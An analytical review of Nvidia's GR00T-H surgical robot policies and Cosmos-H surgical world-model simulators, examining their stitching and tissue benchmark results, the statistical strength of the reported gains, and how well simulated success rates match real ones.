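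GR00T-H gained less from the clips than ACT did. The team suggests this is because GR00T-H had already learned from surgical data. That is plausible, since the clips for the cutting task came from ImitateCholec, which probably overlaps with the pig gallbladder recordings in GR00T-H's training data. It remains unclear how much the Versius operations contributed. Nelson and colleagues don't report post-training copies of the model with different amounts of Versius data and comparing them on the same robots.

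### GR00T-H-N1.7

In June 2026 Nvidia released GR00T-H-N1.7, which it post-trained on the same Open-H data but starting from GR00T N1.7 instead of N1.6. The new version also has about 3 billion parameters and a diffusion transformer for movements. Unlike the first version, it is available for commercial use.

The largest changes are in the base model. Cosmos-Reason2-2B replaces the earlier vision-language model. Nvidia also trained GR00T N1.7 on 20,854 hours of video from people who wore cameras as they worked, with their hands tracked. Nvidia argues that robots can learn from this video because humanoid robots and people share enough features, including two hands and a first-person view. In its experiments, increasing the amount of human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. Nvidia later described the training data as about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations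 and human video, plus 8,000 hours of simulation.

This could also help surgical robots, particularly with coordinating two arms. But much of the improvement Nvidia describes concerns robot hands with many movable fingers. A surgical instrument usually has one pair of jaws on a long shaft, so better general training won't necessarily improve suturing.

Nvidia has published no test results for GR00T-H-N1.7. Its code guide covers installation, fine-tuning and licensing. Nvidia's *GR00T-H-N1.7* repository links to the April paper, but that paper tested N1.6. *SurgVIL*, which came out in August, also used N1.6.

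One company has tried the new base model on surgical data without the Open-H post-training. Huang, Matlock and Reich (2026), in *HumynexSurg-1*, recorded 36 minutes of a surgeon performing liposuction on pig tissue. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on two sessions and had it predict the movement of the surgeon's hand in a third. Each run took 36 minutes on one chip. The predictions were off by an average of 11.2 pixels, worse than the 7.7-pixel error from assuming that the hand would stay still. With so little data and no robot carrying out the movements, this is a poor test of what GR00T N1.7 can do in surgery, and it provides no evidence about GR00T-H-N1.7.

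GR00T-H-N1.7 appears to be the latest version. As of September 2026, Nvidia's card for the original model still directed users to N1.7 as the newer release.

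## How well GR00T-H performed in tests

The main question about GR00T-H is whether post-training on Open-H made it better at surgery than the general model it came from. In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier general models on a stitching task, and all three did worse than a much smaller model trained only on recordings of that task.

### The stitching benchmark

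SutureBot uses a dVRK-Si, a silicone pad with a cut in it, and a needle with thread attached. The robot has to pick up the needle with its left gripper, hand it to the right one, push it through both sides of the cut (the "throw"), pull it free and tie a knot. A separate model uses the endoscope image to choose the instruction for each stage. The results hardly changed when a person chose the instructions instead.

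Each robot-control model had ten attempts. If it failed a stage, the team reset the scene and let it try the next stage, so the table shows ten tries at each. The last column counts the attempts in which the robot completed the whole stitch without help.

| Model | Pickup and handover | Throw | Pulling through | Knot | Complete stitch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
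| π0 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GR00T N1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ACT, the small model, predicts the next 60 movements, which take two seconds, and the robot carries out the first 20 before the model predicts again. This version also takes a written instruction, so one network can handle every stage. The other three models are VLAs pretrained on large amounts of general data.

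ACT significantly outperformed GR00T N1 and OpenVLA-OFT, but its advantage over π0 fell just short of significance. The p-value was 0.018, and Haworth's team had set a threshold of 0.0167 to allow for three comparisons. Nelson and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that ACT significantly outperformed all the VLAs.

Haworth and colleagues also tried surgical post-training, on a smaller scale than Open-H. They trained π0 further on 20,000 recordings, mostly of gallbladder removal, and then fine-tuned it on stitching. This version completed 13 of 40 stages and no whole stitches, while the ordinary π0 completed 21 stages. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the only sign of a benefit was slightly faster training. It was therefore far from obvious in advance that Open-H would help.

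The benchmark also measured precision. Before each attempt, the team marked the target points on the pad in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, and afterwards measured how far the thread was from them. ACT missed the entry point by an average of 1.5 millimetres and the exit point by 2.6. The GR00T-H results give the stages completed but not these distances. Neither set of tests measured thread tension or tissue damage, both of which would matter in a patient.

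### The models GR00T-H competed with

Nelson's team compared GR00T-H with three other models, all fine-tuned on the SutureBot recordings. The most informative comparison is with GR00T N1.6, the base model, because it differs from GR00T-H only in having no surgical post-training. Another of the models, ACT, had performed best in 2025.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built LingBot-VA, the third rival, to predict the coming video and the robot's movements together (*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*). The surgical version predicts how the scene should look next, then works out which movements would produce that change. GR00T-H and ACT predict movements directly from the current images.

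The comparison with LingBot-VA is weak. LingBot-VA's surgical training used only 50 hours of Open-H data, all from Johns Hopkins dVRK-Si robots, while GR00T-H's used 601 hours. The team tested LingBot-VA in a separate session, matching the range of set-ups as best it could, and acknowledges leaving many of the model's settings unexplored. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* describes a newer version, LingBot-VA 2.0 (2026), whose developers designed its components for robot control from the start instead of adapting a general video generator.

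π0 is missing from these tests, although it was the best of the general VLAs in 2025. GR00T N1.6 is the right comparison for measuring the effect of Open-H, but beating it doesn't establish that GR00T-H is better than the strongest general model available.

### A complete stitch

For the main test, the team set up the robot, pad and needle in 20 different arrangements. GR00T-H, GR00T N1.6 and ACT each made one attempt at each arrangement before the team moved on to the next, so no model could get an easier set of needle positions. Each attempt ended at the first failure.

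GR00T-H completed the pickup and handover in all 20 attempts, compared with 16 for GR00T N1.6 and 12 for LingBot-VA. It also completed the throw in 12 attempts, compared with 4 each for ACT and GR00T N1.6 and 1 for LingBot-VA. GR00T-H finished 5 stitches (25%), while the other three models finished none.

There is no p-value for this result in the paper, but one is easy to calculate. Suppose GR00T-H and GR00T N1.6 were equally good, and 5 of their 40 attempts happened to succeed. The probability that all 5 would belong to the same model is

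$$p = 2 \cdot \frac{\binom{20}{5}}{\binom{40}{5}} = 2 \cdot \frac{15{,}504}{658{,}008} \approx 0.047$$

Fisher's exact test, which Nelson and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, gives a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. However, GR00T-H was compared with three rivals, which gave it three chances of a lucky result. The team's usual correction for this (Holm-Bonferroni) raises the p-value to about 0.14, so GR00T-H's lead over any single rival isn't statistically significant.

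The combined results are stronger evidence that GR00T-H is better. It succeeded in 5 of its 20 attempts, while ACT and GR00T N1.6 failed in all 40 of theirs, in the same arrangements. If the three models were equally good, the chance that all 5 successes would belong to GR00T-H would be about 0.3%. Its lead is probably real, but the size of that lead is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 9% to 49%, compared with 0% to 17% for each of the other two models.

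The zeros also make the rivals look worse at the later stages than the evidence warrants. ACT and GR00T N1.6 each got past the throw only four times. GR00T-H finished 5 of the 12 stitches that got that far, and a model with the same ability would still fail all four attempts about 12% of the time. GR00T-H's advantage is clearest at the throw, which it got past in 12 of 20 attempts, compared with 4 of 20 for each rival (p-value of about 0.02 before correction).

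ACT completed none of 20 stitches, although it had completed 3 of 10 in 2025. Nelson's team points out that instruments had worn and cameras had changed since the original tests, and suggests that training on varied data made GR00T-H more resilient to such changes. This is plausible, and such resilience would be valuable in hospitals, where staff routinely replace instruments and cameras. But GR00T-H completed only 25% of stitches on the altered robot, no better than the 30% ACT completed on the original one. The gap between the two models might be much smaller in a laboratory that records new demonstrations on its current hardware.

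### An unfamiliar wound in different light

The next test used a wound shape absent from the training recordings and an external lamp instead of the endoscope's light. The team scored the stages of stitching separately because so few attempts had produced a full stitch under familiar conditions.

| Stage | GR00T-H | GR00T N1.6 | ACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pickup and handover | 70% | 40% | 15% |
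| Throw and extraction | 42.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Knot | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Average | 54% | 30% | 5% |

GR00T-H's advantage is again largest when the needle goes through the pad. The two GR00T models were about equally good at tying the knot.

The paper's text gives 10 trials per stage, but the figure caption gives 20. The caption is probably right, because 20 pass-or-fail scores cannot produce 42.5%, but 17 successes out of 40 can. The team would have 40 scores if it scored throw and extraction separately, 20 times each.

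The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. If each model had 30, averages of 54% and 30% correspond to about 16 and 9 successes, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.12. With 60 trials per model, the p-value is about 0.02. Nelson and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing only that surgical post-training "may improve robustness".

Because the wound and the light changed together, it's impossible to tell which lowered the scores. The 2025 tests changed them one at a time. π0 completed 19 of 40 stages on new wounds, almost as many as the 21 on the familiar one, but only 7 under a dimmer lamp from the side. ACT fell from 30 stages to 18 on new wounds and 19 under the dimmer lamp. Lighting may therefore account for much of the drop in the VLAs' scores, and training on more kinds of light could by itself improve a surgical model a lot.

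### A third of the fine-tuning data

Nelson's team tested whether surgical post-training reduces the number of recordings a laboratory needs by fine-tuning the models on either all six hours of the stitching data or about two hours of it. They ran ten trials of each version at each of three stages.

With two hours of data, GR00T-H and ACT both averaged a success rate of about 47%, and GR00T N1.6 about 20%. With six hours, GR00T-H reached 73%, ACT 50% and GR00T N1.6 37%. GR00T-H therefore did better with two hours of data than its base model, GR00T N1.6, did with six. At six hours, GR00T-H succeeded in 22 of 30 trials and GR00T N1.6 in 11, a difference with a p-value of about 0.01 before correction. GR00T-H's lead over ACT, which succeeded in 15 trials, is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.11.

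ACT barely improved when its data tripled from two hours to six. GR00T-H's advantage over ACT is therefore that it improved more with the extra four hours. With only two hours of data, a laboratory would have done just as well with ACT, which is far smaller.

A more serious problem with this test is that GR00T-H had already trained on SutureBot. The list of post-training data includes the SutureBot recordings twice, once within a large Johns Hopkins group and once as a separate group that supplied about 2.5 million examples, or 3.7% of the total. Nelson and colleagues do not describe removing the recordings that they held back in fine-tuning. Unless they did, the "two-hour" version of GR00T-H had already trained on most or all of the other four hours during post-training, while the two-hour versions of ACT and GR00T N1.6 had not.

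Because GR00T-H's post-training data included SutureBot, the result is a poor estimate of what another hospital or laboratory would save. Open-H would not normally include the new user's task, so GR00T-H would start without that advantage. A fairer test would repeat the comparison with SutureBot removed from the post-training data.

### Three robots

Nelson's team also compared GR00T-H with GR00T N1.6 on two other robots. On CMR's Versius, the models moved blocks between pegs after fine-tuning on 5.2 hours of recordings. On Virtual Incision's MIRA, they picked up a needle after fine-tuning on 22 minutes of recordings. The comparison on the third robot, the dVRK-Si, used the stitching stages and the full six hours of data.

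GR00T-H did better on all three robots, and the difference in the overall average is statistically significant (p < 0.001). That p-value is for the robots combined, so it doesn't show that the gain is equally certain for each one.

The MIRA results are the most interesting because GR00T-H had no earlier training on that robot, whereas it had already trained on peg transfer with Versius and stitching with the dVRK-Si. Both models had to learn MIRA's movements from the same 22 minutes of data, so GR00T-H's advantage must have come from recordings of other robots.

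Even so, the test covered only one short task on one new robot. Needle pickup is also among GR00T-H's best skills, and the post-training data contains hundreds of examples of it on the dVRK. Developers therefore can't conclude much from this result about whether a new robot could also learn to stitch.

### Pork belly and compounding errors

The test closest to surgery used pork belly with the skin on. The team divided a complete stitch into 29 steps, from picking up the needle to cutting the thread, and gave GR00T-H ten trials at each. It succeeded in 64% of the 290 trials.

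GR00T-H's success rate varied widely between steps. It picked up the needle and put it down in every trial, and it completed all 30 trials of the three knot-tying steps. It passed the needle between grippers successfully in 28 of 30 trials. But it held the wound open in only 4 of 10 trials and grasped the thread's loose end in 14 of 30. Cutting was worst, with 2 successes in 10 at one cut and 3 in 10 at the other. The team suspects that the cutting motion is too quick and precise for the policy. No rival model was tested on the pork belly, so the results show how GR00T-H performs on real tissue but not how much Open-H contributed.

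It would be easy to read 64% as the chance of completing a stitch. It is the average for a single step, and a stitch needs all 29. If every step had a 64% chance of success, independently of the others, and the robot never retried a failed step, the probability of completing the sequence would be

$$0.64^{29} \approx 0.0000024$$

or about twice in a million attempts. This is also the most favorable case for an average of 64%, because a product with a fixed average is largest when all its factors are equal. The two cuts alone would both succeed in only 6% of attempts (0.2 × 0.3). Using the scores that Nelson and colleagues give for 18 of the steps, and assuming the other 11 are equal, lowers the estimate to about three in ten million.

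None of these assumptions is quite true, so the figure isn't a forecast. A robot that misses the thread can often reach for it again, which raises the chance of finishing. Good light and a good needle position make many steps easier at once, so a lucky attempt may go much further than the formula predicts. But a step can also succeed and still leave the needle at a bad angle for the next one. Trials that test each step separately can miss this, so a full sequence could be harder than the individual scores suggest.

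The stitching benchmark allows a rough check of the formula because it has scores for both individual stages and whole stitches. ACT's four stage scores in 2025 multiply to 26%, and it completed 3 stitches in 10. GR00T-H averaged 73% over three stages, which implies at most 39% for the whole stitch, and it achieved 25%. Its base model, GR00T N1.6, averaged 37%, which implies at most 5%, so its score of 0 in 20 is unsurprising. Multiplication also makes the difference between the models look larger. GR00T-H's average stage score was twice that of its base model, but it was up to eight times as likely to finish a stitch if the formula holds.

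Errors add up even for a much more reliable robot. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) describes a robot that held the thread while a surgeon stitched artificial tissue. It succeeded on 23 of 25 stitches, or 92%. But the surgeon worked in rounds of five, and the robot completed only 3 of 5 rounds, close to the 66% expected if each stitch has an independent 92% chance of success. The surgeon could also help by nudging the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper. An autonomous robot would need far higher reliability per step, or a dependable way to detect failures and recover from them. GR00T-H cannot detect unexpected events such as a tear in the tissue.

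### What made the difference

The tests are fairly good evidence that post-training on Open-H improved GR00T N1.6. GR00T-H had a better average in every comparison, across three robots, and some of the differences are too large to attribute to chance. The tests are much less informative about which part of Open-H was responsible.

Perhaps any large set of surgical recordings would have helped, by teaching the model how instruments, thread and tissue look through an endoscope. The π0 experiment with gallbladder recordings is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, but it used a different model and data from a single procedure.

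A second possibility is that GR00T-H did well mainly because it had trained for longer than its rivals on stitching with Johns Hopkins robots. The university supplied 40% of the post-training examples, owns the robot in the stitching tests and recorded the benchmark. Its contribution includes needle pickups, 17 hours of wound closure and SutureBot itself. LingBot-VA also trained on 50 hours from these robots and still did badly, but its design and settings differ too much from GR00T-H's for that result to rule out this explanation.

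The third possibility is that training on a variety of robots improved the model. Only this would justify collecting data from dozens of institutions. The MIRA results are the best evidence for it, but a model post-trained only on dVRK recordings might have done just as well on MIRA, and nobody has compared the two models.

Three more post-training runs would largely answer the question: one on the Johns Hopkins data alone, one on everything except Johns Hopkins, and one on everything except SutureBot. Open X-Embodiment ran the same kind of test by leaving out the WidowX recordings. GR00T-H's post-training took only a day and a half, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

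GR00T-H's developers had also tuned it partly with a simulator trained on SutureBot, so the benchmark was not a fresh test for it. Nelson and colleagues don't describe comparable tuning for ACT or GR00T N1.6. Choosing the version that stitches best and then reporting its stitching results tends to exaggerate performance, though it's hard to guess by how much.

### Later tests

The most useful later evidence comes from *SurgVIL*, an August 2026 project that added clips from surgical videos to laboratory recordings. *SurgVIL* compared ACT, π0 and GR00T-H on two tasks, picking up a needle and cutting the duct or artery of a gallbladder, with 20 trials per condition. The team tested every policy on the same tissue arrangement before moving the tissue. A trial failed if it took more than 40 seconds or if the robot seemed likely to cause damage.

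Each cell in the table shows two success counts. The first is for a policy fine-tuned on laboratory recordings alone, and the second is for one fine-tuned on the clips as well.

| Test | ACT | π0 | GR00T-H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needle on practice pad | 17, 17 | 12, 10 | 19, 17 |
| Needle on pig liver and gallbladder | 1, 10 | 2, 5 | 8, 10 |
| Needle on chicken with fake blood | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 4, 7 |
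| Cutting a model gallbladder | 16, 17 | 10, 13 | 16, 14 |
| Cutting a real gallbladder | 3, 14 | 0, 7 | 4, 11 |
| Cutting with unusual or partly covered anatomy | 3, 10 | 2, 4 | 5, 10 |

With laboratory recordings alone, GR00T-H was the best of the three on tissue, succeeding in 21 of 80 trials across four tests, compared with 8 for ACT and 5 for π0. Most of its lead over ACT came from the needle task. In cutting, GR00T-H succeeded in 9 of 40 trials on tissue and ACT in 6, even though GR00T-H's post-training included many hours of pig gallbladder surgery. Policies without the clips often misjudged depth or targeted the wrong tube.

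Once ACT and GR00T-H had both been trained on the clips of real tissue, the difference between them disappeared, and each succeeded in 38 of 80 trials on tissue. This suggests that surgical post-training is most valuable to laboratories whose own recordings show only plastic. Those that can add several hundred suitable clips of real tissue may do equally well with ACT, the smaller model.

*SurgVIL* didn't test GR00T N1.6, so it can't show how much of GR00T-H's lead came from Open-H and how much from the base model. It also isn't independent, since its team comes from Johns Hopkins and Nvidia and includes several of the people who built GR00T-H. The team used a dVRK-Si again. For the original tests, the paper credits the evaluation to three people from Johns Hopkins, two from CMR and one from Nvidia.

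No laboratory outside the project appears to have published a test of GR00T-H on a robot, and Nvidia hasn't published a SutureBot score for GR00T-H-N1.7. An outside test would be relatively easy by the standards of surgical research, because the model weights and stitching recordings are public, the practice pad is sold commercially, and Haworth and colleagues published the plans for the fixtures that hold the instruments and cameras in place. A group with its own dVRK-Si could fine-tune GR00T-H and GR00T N1.6 on its own recordings and test both in the same setups.

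## Models that predict surgical video

In the stitching tests, someone had to reset the needle, thread and pad before every attempt, and the pork-belly test alone took 290 attempts. A world model lets developers do some of this testing without a robot. It predicts what the camera will show next from the current image and the robot's next movements. To test a policy, a developer connects it to the world model instead of a robot. The policy outputs movements, the world model generates the resulting images, and the policy uses those images to output its next movements.

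In the notation used earlier, a policy computes an action $a_t$ from an observation $o_t$. A world model instead learns which images are likely to follow from both:

$$p(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+K} \mid o_t,\ a_t, \dots, a_{t+K-1})$$

An ordinary video generator does not take the robot's actions as input. Given a picture of open jaws beside a needle, it might produce a realistic clip of the jaws picking up the needle even if the policy had commanded them to move away, and that clip would be useless for testing the policy.

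A physics simulator also responds to commands, but it calculates their effects from equations that programmers supply. Most of Nvidia's Medical Physics Simulation framework, released in July 2026, works this way. Nvidia says the framework's surgical module computes how soft tissue deforms and lets the user feel the resistance through the controls, at more than 30 frames a second on one consumer graphics chip. The Next Web's *Nvidia's open-source simulator trains surgical robots in under two minutes* (2026) reports that the framework cut the time needed to train a robot to thread a catheter through an artery from five hours to under two minutes. This measures only training speed; how well the robot would steer in a patient depends on how closely the virtual artery resembles a real one.

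A physics simulator follows its equations and produces the same result every time, but somebody has to specify the properties of every material, and even advanced simulators handle tissue with several layers poorly. A world model learns the appearance of blood, smoke and wet surfaces from recordings, but what it shows may be physically impossible. Developers can also combine the two approaches. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-H-Surgical*, a non-commercial member of the Cosmos-H family, can turn a simulator's output into realistic-looking video.

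Developers can use a world model to make training data as well as to test policies. They give it a real image and a new series of movements, and it returns a video that already has matching kinematics. So far there is more evidence for using world models to test policies than to make training data.

These models are appealing for testing because they save time. surgrob's *Surgical robotics beyond NVIDIA GTC* (2026) reports 600 tests in 40 minutes instead of two days. One copy of Nvidia's standard surgical simulator generates about ten frames a second, and an attempt at a stitching step can last 750 frames, which would take about 75 seconds to generate. At that length, finishing 600 attempts in 40 minutes would take about 19 copies running at once. A developer can rent enough chips to run them, but hardly any laboratory has 19 surgical robots.

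### One image and 12 movements

Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator is the world model that Nelson and colleagues trained on Open-H. It has 2 billion parameters and started as Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a general video model from Nvidia.

The user supplies one endoscope image, 512 by 288 pixels, and the robot's next 12 movements. The model generates the next 12 frames by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, much as GR00T-H does for movements. At about ten frames a second, the 12 frames cover 1.2 seconds. The last generated frame becomes the starting image for the next 12 movements, and the process repeats for as long as the user wants. Because each round starts from a single image, the model loses track of anything hidden in that image, such as a needle behind an instrument.

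Each movement is a list of 44 numbers. A two-armed dVRK needs 20, ten for each arm as in the SutureBot recordings, and the software fills the other 24 with zeros. Versius uses more than 20 because its console also sends signals from thumbsticks and the controls for the instruments' electric current. This common format lets one model simulate nine robots, including Versius, several versions of the dVRK, Tuodao's Torin and a robot from Moon Surgical. As with GR00T-H, the movements are relative to the instrument's current position, and the team scaled them separately for each robot.

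The training mixture had 32 datasets. Versius-500, CMR's set of clinical recordings, supplied half of the examples, compared with the 20% that Nelson and colleagues allowed it in GR00T-H. Each of the four operations made up an equal share of the Versius half. Because there were 79 hours of gallbladder removal and 169 hours of prostate removal, an hour of gallbladder removal had about twice the weight of an hour of prostate removal. Training ran for 42,000 steps on 64 chips and used about 43 million examples.

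To test the model, the team set aside 5% of the episodes and used two from each of 25 datasets. It gave the model the first image and the recorded movements from each episode, then compared the generated video with the real one for 72 frames, or about 7 seconds. It excluded the other seven datasets because their test episodes were too short. The model generated each episode three times from different random noise, for up to 150 videos.

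The team compared the generated video with the original using L1, the average difference between matching pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark. On benchtop scenes, the generated video stayed close to the original and got worse only gradually. On tissue, it matched less well from the start and varied more between attempts, as one would expect given the moving light, wet reflections and soft anatomy inside a body. Error also jumped slightly at the boundaries between 12-frame rounds.

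The tissue result comes from at most 14 episodes, which include operations on patients as well as work on cadavers and removed organs. It may also be too favorable to Versius if the training set included other one-minute pieces of the same operations.

Seven seconds is also short compared with a policy test, which can run for 1,000 frames. That takes 84 rounds, and errors carry over from each round to the next, so a model that is still accurate after six rounds may be very inaccurate by the eightieth.

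### What a pixel comparison misses

Suppose the needle covers 200 of the image's 147,456 pixels, and the model leaves it out altogether. If those pixels are wrong by half the brightness range, the average error rises by

$$\frac{200 \times 0.5}{147{,}456} \approx 0.0007$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the whole picture 1% too bright adds 0.01, about 15 times as much. By this measure, a video with no needle can beat one that shows the needle correctly in slightly wrong light. SSIM is less sensitive to brightness, but it also averages over the picture, most of which is background.

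Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure shows whether the instruments are in the right place or whether the tissue reacts plausibly. They tried comparing the positions of real and generated instruments directly, but found this too unreliable across so many robots.

A public copy of the model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos H Surgical Simulator* describes an April 2026 update that fixed a bug in the part of the network that takes in the robot's movements. The fix lowered the pixel error by 17% and the average distance between the real and generated instruments from 84 to 67, presumably in pixels. If the images were 512 pixels wide, the corrected model still drew instruments, on average, about an eighth of the picture's width from where they belonged. Part of that distance could come from software failing to find an instrument or confusing two of them. Even so, an error of this size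 would matter a great deal in a test of whether a gripper reaches a needle.

Tissue is harder to check because the video shows only its surface. A surgeon who pulls twice as hard on a gallbladder may produce almost the same picture until the tissue tears. If surgeons in the recordings nearly always stopped in time, the model has had few examples of tearing to learn from, and it may show tissue stretching past the point where it would tear.

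These comparisons also require a real video of the same movements. When a policy controls the simulator, it soon makes movements that nobody recorded, so there is no real video to compare with the simulated frames. A developer can instead check whether policies that succeed in the simulator also succeed on the robot.

### Whether simulated scores match real ones

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports this check with an earlier world model for a single robot, the dVRK-Si. The model has nearly the same design as Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator. The team trained it on about 13 hours of stitching practice, including failures recorded on purpose.

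They then tested three policies (π0, GR00T N1 and GR00T N1.5), each at half and full training, on needle pickup, handover, throw and knot tying. This gave 24 pairs of real and simulated scores to compare. Each real score came from ten attempts on the robot. Each simulated attempt started from the first endoscope image of a real attempt, and the team ran it three times with different random noise.

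When people judged the generated videos, the simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.718, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The team also built an automatic judge from V-JEPA 2, a general video model, by training a small classifier on 2,310 labelled clips. It marks an attempt as failed if something physically odd, such as a gripper passing through an object, happens before the task succeeds. With this judge, the correlation was 0.756. The judge agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other.

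This is decent evidence that the simulator can separate good policies from bad ones. The 95% confidence interval for the automatic result is wide, roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and even that assumes the 24 pairs are independent, which they aren't, because the same policies and tasks recur. Part of the correlation may also come from some tasks being easier than others, both on the robot and in the simulator, but a developer choosing between two policies needs the simulator to rank them correctly on the same task. The automatic correlations within single tasks ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, but each came from only six pairs, too few for a correlation below about 0.81 to be statistically significant. But ten real attempts give a noisy estimate of a policy's true success rate, which probably makes the agreement look worse than it is.

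The simulator also overestimated success rates, by an average of 14 percentage points when people judged the outcomes and 15 with the automatic judge. In some videos, the needle snapped into a gripper that was not properly lined up with it. The opposite error, a needle dropping out of a perfect grasp, also occurred but was less common.

Zbinden and colleagues tested the effect of failures in the training data by training a second version of the simulator on successful recordings only. Its scores were 32.5 percentage points too high. A policy that succeeds 40% of the time would score about 54% in the first simulator and 72% in the second. The average correlation within tasks fell from 0.71 to 0.62, though some of this drop may be noise, since the team generated a third as many videos for the second version. Having fewer videos would not by itself raise the scores, so the larger overestimate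 almost certainly comes from the lack of failures in the training data.

This matters for Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator because labelled failures make up only about 0.1% of Open-H. Nobody has published a comparison of the simulator's scores with real ones on any of its nine robots. Nelson and colleagues call such a comparison an important next step, and the dVRK experiment suggests that the simulated scores will be too high.

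A consistent bias would do little harm when a developer only wants to compare policies. GR00T-H's developers used Cosmos-Surg-dVRK in roughly this way, to narrow down the versions before spending time on the robot. The bias would matter much more if someone quoted a simulated success rate as an estimate of performance on a real robot.

The team also tested a policy for pig gallbladder surgery, using a second version of the simulator trained on 18 hours of recordings of such surgery. The policy successfully placed clips or cut the duct in 7 of 9 attempts on real tissue and 8 of 9 in simulation. This close match is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because a simulator that showed success every time would have been off by only two attempts. A policy that fails more often would provide a better test.

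### A simulator that responds immediately

Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator is too slow for a person to control comfortably. Nvidia (2026) released a faster successor, Cosmos-H-Dreams, on 27 July. It generates about 160 frames a second on one RTX PRO 6000 workstation chip.

*NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues, 2026) describes reaching this speed by training two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher is Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, further trained on dVRK stitching, including dropped needles and failed knots. It removes noise in 35 steps and generates all the frames of a clip together, so an early frame can depend on a later movement. This doesn't work in live use, where the later movements haven't happened yet.

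The student generates each block of up to 12 frames in only two or four steps, using the current movements and a memory of earlier frames. In the first phase of training, it learns to reproduce the teacher's stored results. In the second, it generates longer videos from its own earlier frames, and training uses the teacher's assessment of those videos to make its output more realistic.

In the second phase, the student is trained to continue from its own slightly wrong frames, which counters the video equivalent of covariate shift. Training the teacher on longer clips also helped. The team lengthened the clips in stages from 13 frames to 73, which worked better than starting with long ones. The generated videos still drift, but more slowly.

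The two-step student generates a block of 12 frames in 74 milliseconds. Processing, sending and displaying the picture adds about 82 milliseconds. A person can steer the simulated instruments with a keyboard, a Meta Quest headset or a surgeon's console, and a policy can connect directly to the simulation.

The fast student's picture quality seems only modestly worse than the teacher's. On 12 stitching episodes, LPIPS, a standard measure of perceived difference from the real video, was 0.086 for the teacher and 0.121 for the student. But the errors are concentrated in thin objects. Where the thread folds or crosses itself, the student may generate a false shape, which the teacher does much less.

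The team repeated the comparison with real success rates, again using six versions of three policies and an automatic judge. The table shows the results alongside those of the slower simulator.

| | Cosmos-Surg-dVRK | Cosmos-H-Dreams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation, needle pickup | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, throw | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Correlation, handover | 0.66 | −0.39 |
| Correlation, knot tying | 0.73 | −0.24 |
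| Correlation, all tasks together | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Average error in success rate | 15 points too high | 12 points too low |

The overall correlation of 0.70 between robot and simulator results is misleading because it also reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. Within the four tasks, the correlations average only 0.20. For handover and knot tying, the policies that did better on the robot tended to do worse in the simulator. With six policies, neither negative correlation is distinguishable from zero, but there is no sign that the simulator is useful for comparing policies on these two tasks.

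Gamazo Tejero and colleagues conclude that the fast model can't yet replace the slower one for delicate two-handed work. A developer could use the fast model for a first check of needle pickup or throws and the slower simulator for the other steps. The researchers have not yet tested whether episodes generated with Cosmos-H-Dreams improve a policy on a real robot.

### The demonstration with Versius Plus

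CMR and the engineering firm Cambridge Consultants worked with Nvidia to connect Cosmos-H-Dreams to the Versius console. The software converts the console's signals, such as the positions of both hands and the state of the grippers, into the 44-number format. The surgeon uses the normal controls, but the picture comes from the model and no instrument moves.

In July 2026, CMR demonstrated the model with its newer robot, Versius Plus. A surgeon might one day use the model's predictions to preview a risky step.

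The demonstration is good evidence that a commercial console can drive a world model in real time. It is much weaker evidence that the predictions are right, because all the published measurements for Cosmos-H-Dreams come from stitching pads on the dVRK. Nvidia also writes that CMR and Cambridge Consultants use the model to generate patient-specific simulations. The model can start from an image of a particular patient's anatomy, but one image doesn't show how firmly the tissue is attached or where a vessel runs behind it. The model would therefore base its prediction of how the tissue responds mostly on other patients' operations.

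### Simulated gallbladder operations

On 20 October 2026, Nvidia released Cosmos3-H-Dreams, which simulates gallbladder removal inside a patient. 东方财富网's *英伟达推出AI手术模拟器Cosmos3-H-Dreams 基于真实胆囊切除术录像训练* (2026) reports that, to Nvidia's knowledge, no earlier simulator had both been trained on clinical recordings of this operation and responded to the instruments in real time. The recordings come from Versius, and the model runs on a single RTX PRO 6000 chip, as its predecessor does.

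*英伟达推出临床手术AI模拟器，基于真实手术录像训练而成*, by 许, is the most detailed public account. The new model starts from Cosmos3-H-Embodied-Nano, which was already trained on Open-H and has 16 billion parameters, eight times as many as the earlier simulator. The new model works with 832 by 480 pixel video and receives 28 control numbers ten times a second. The numbers describe the position and orientation of both arms, the grippers, the electric current and the thumbsticks.

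Nvidia again trained a teacher model first, on clips of 24 and then 72 frames, and used it to train student models that continue from their own output. It also added a component that compresses the memory of earlier frames, which would otherwise keep growing during a long session. Developers can choose a student that takes four steps per block and gives a better picture, or a faster one that takes two. Nvidia trained the two-step student separately because skipping steps in the four-step one would not have given the same result.

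In Nvidia's demonstration, two generated videos begin with the same frame and then diverge because the operator moved the instruments differently in each. This shows that the model responds to commands, which a plain video generator would not, but it doesn't establish that either video matches what would have happened in the patient.

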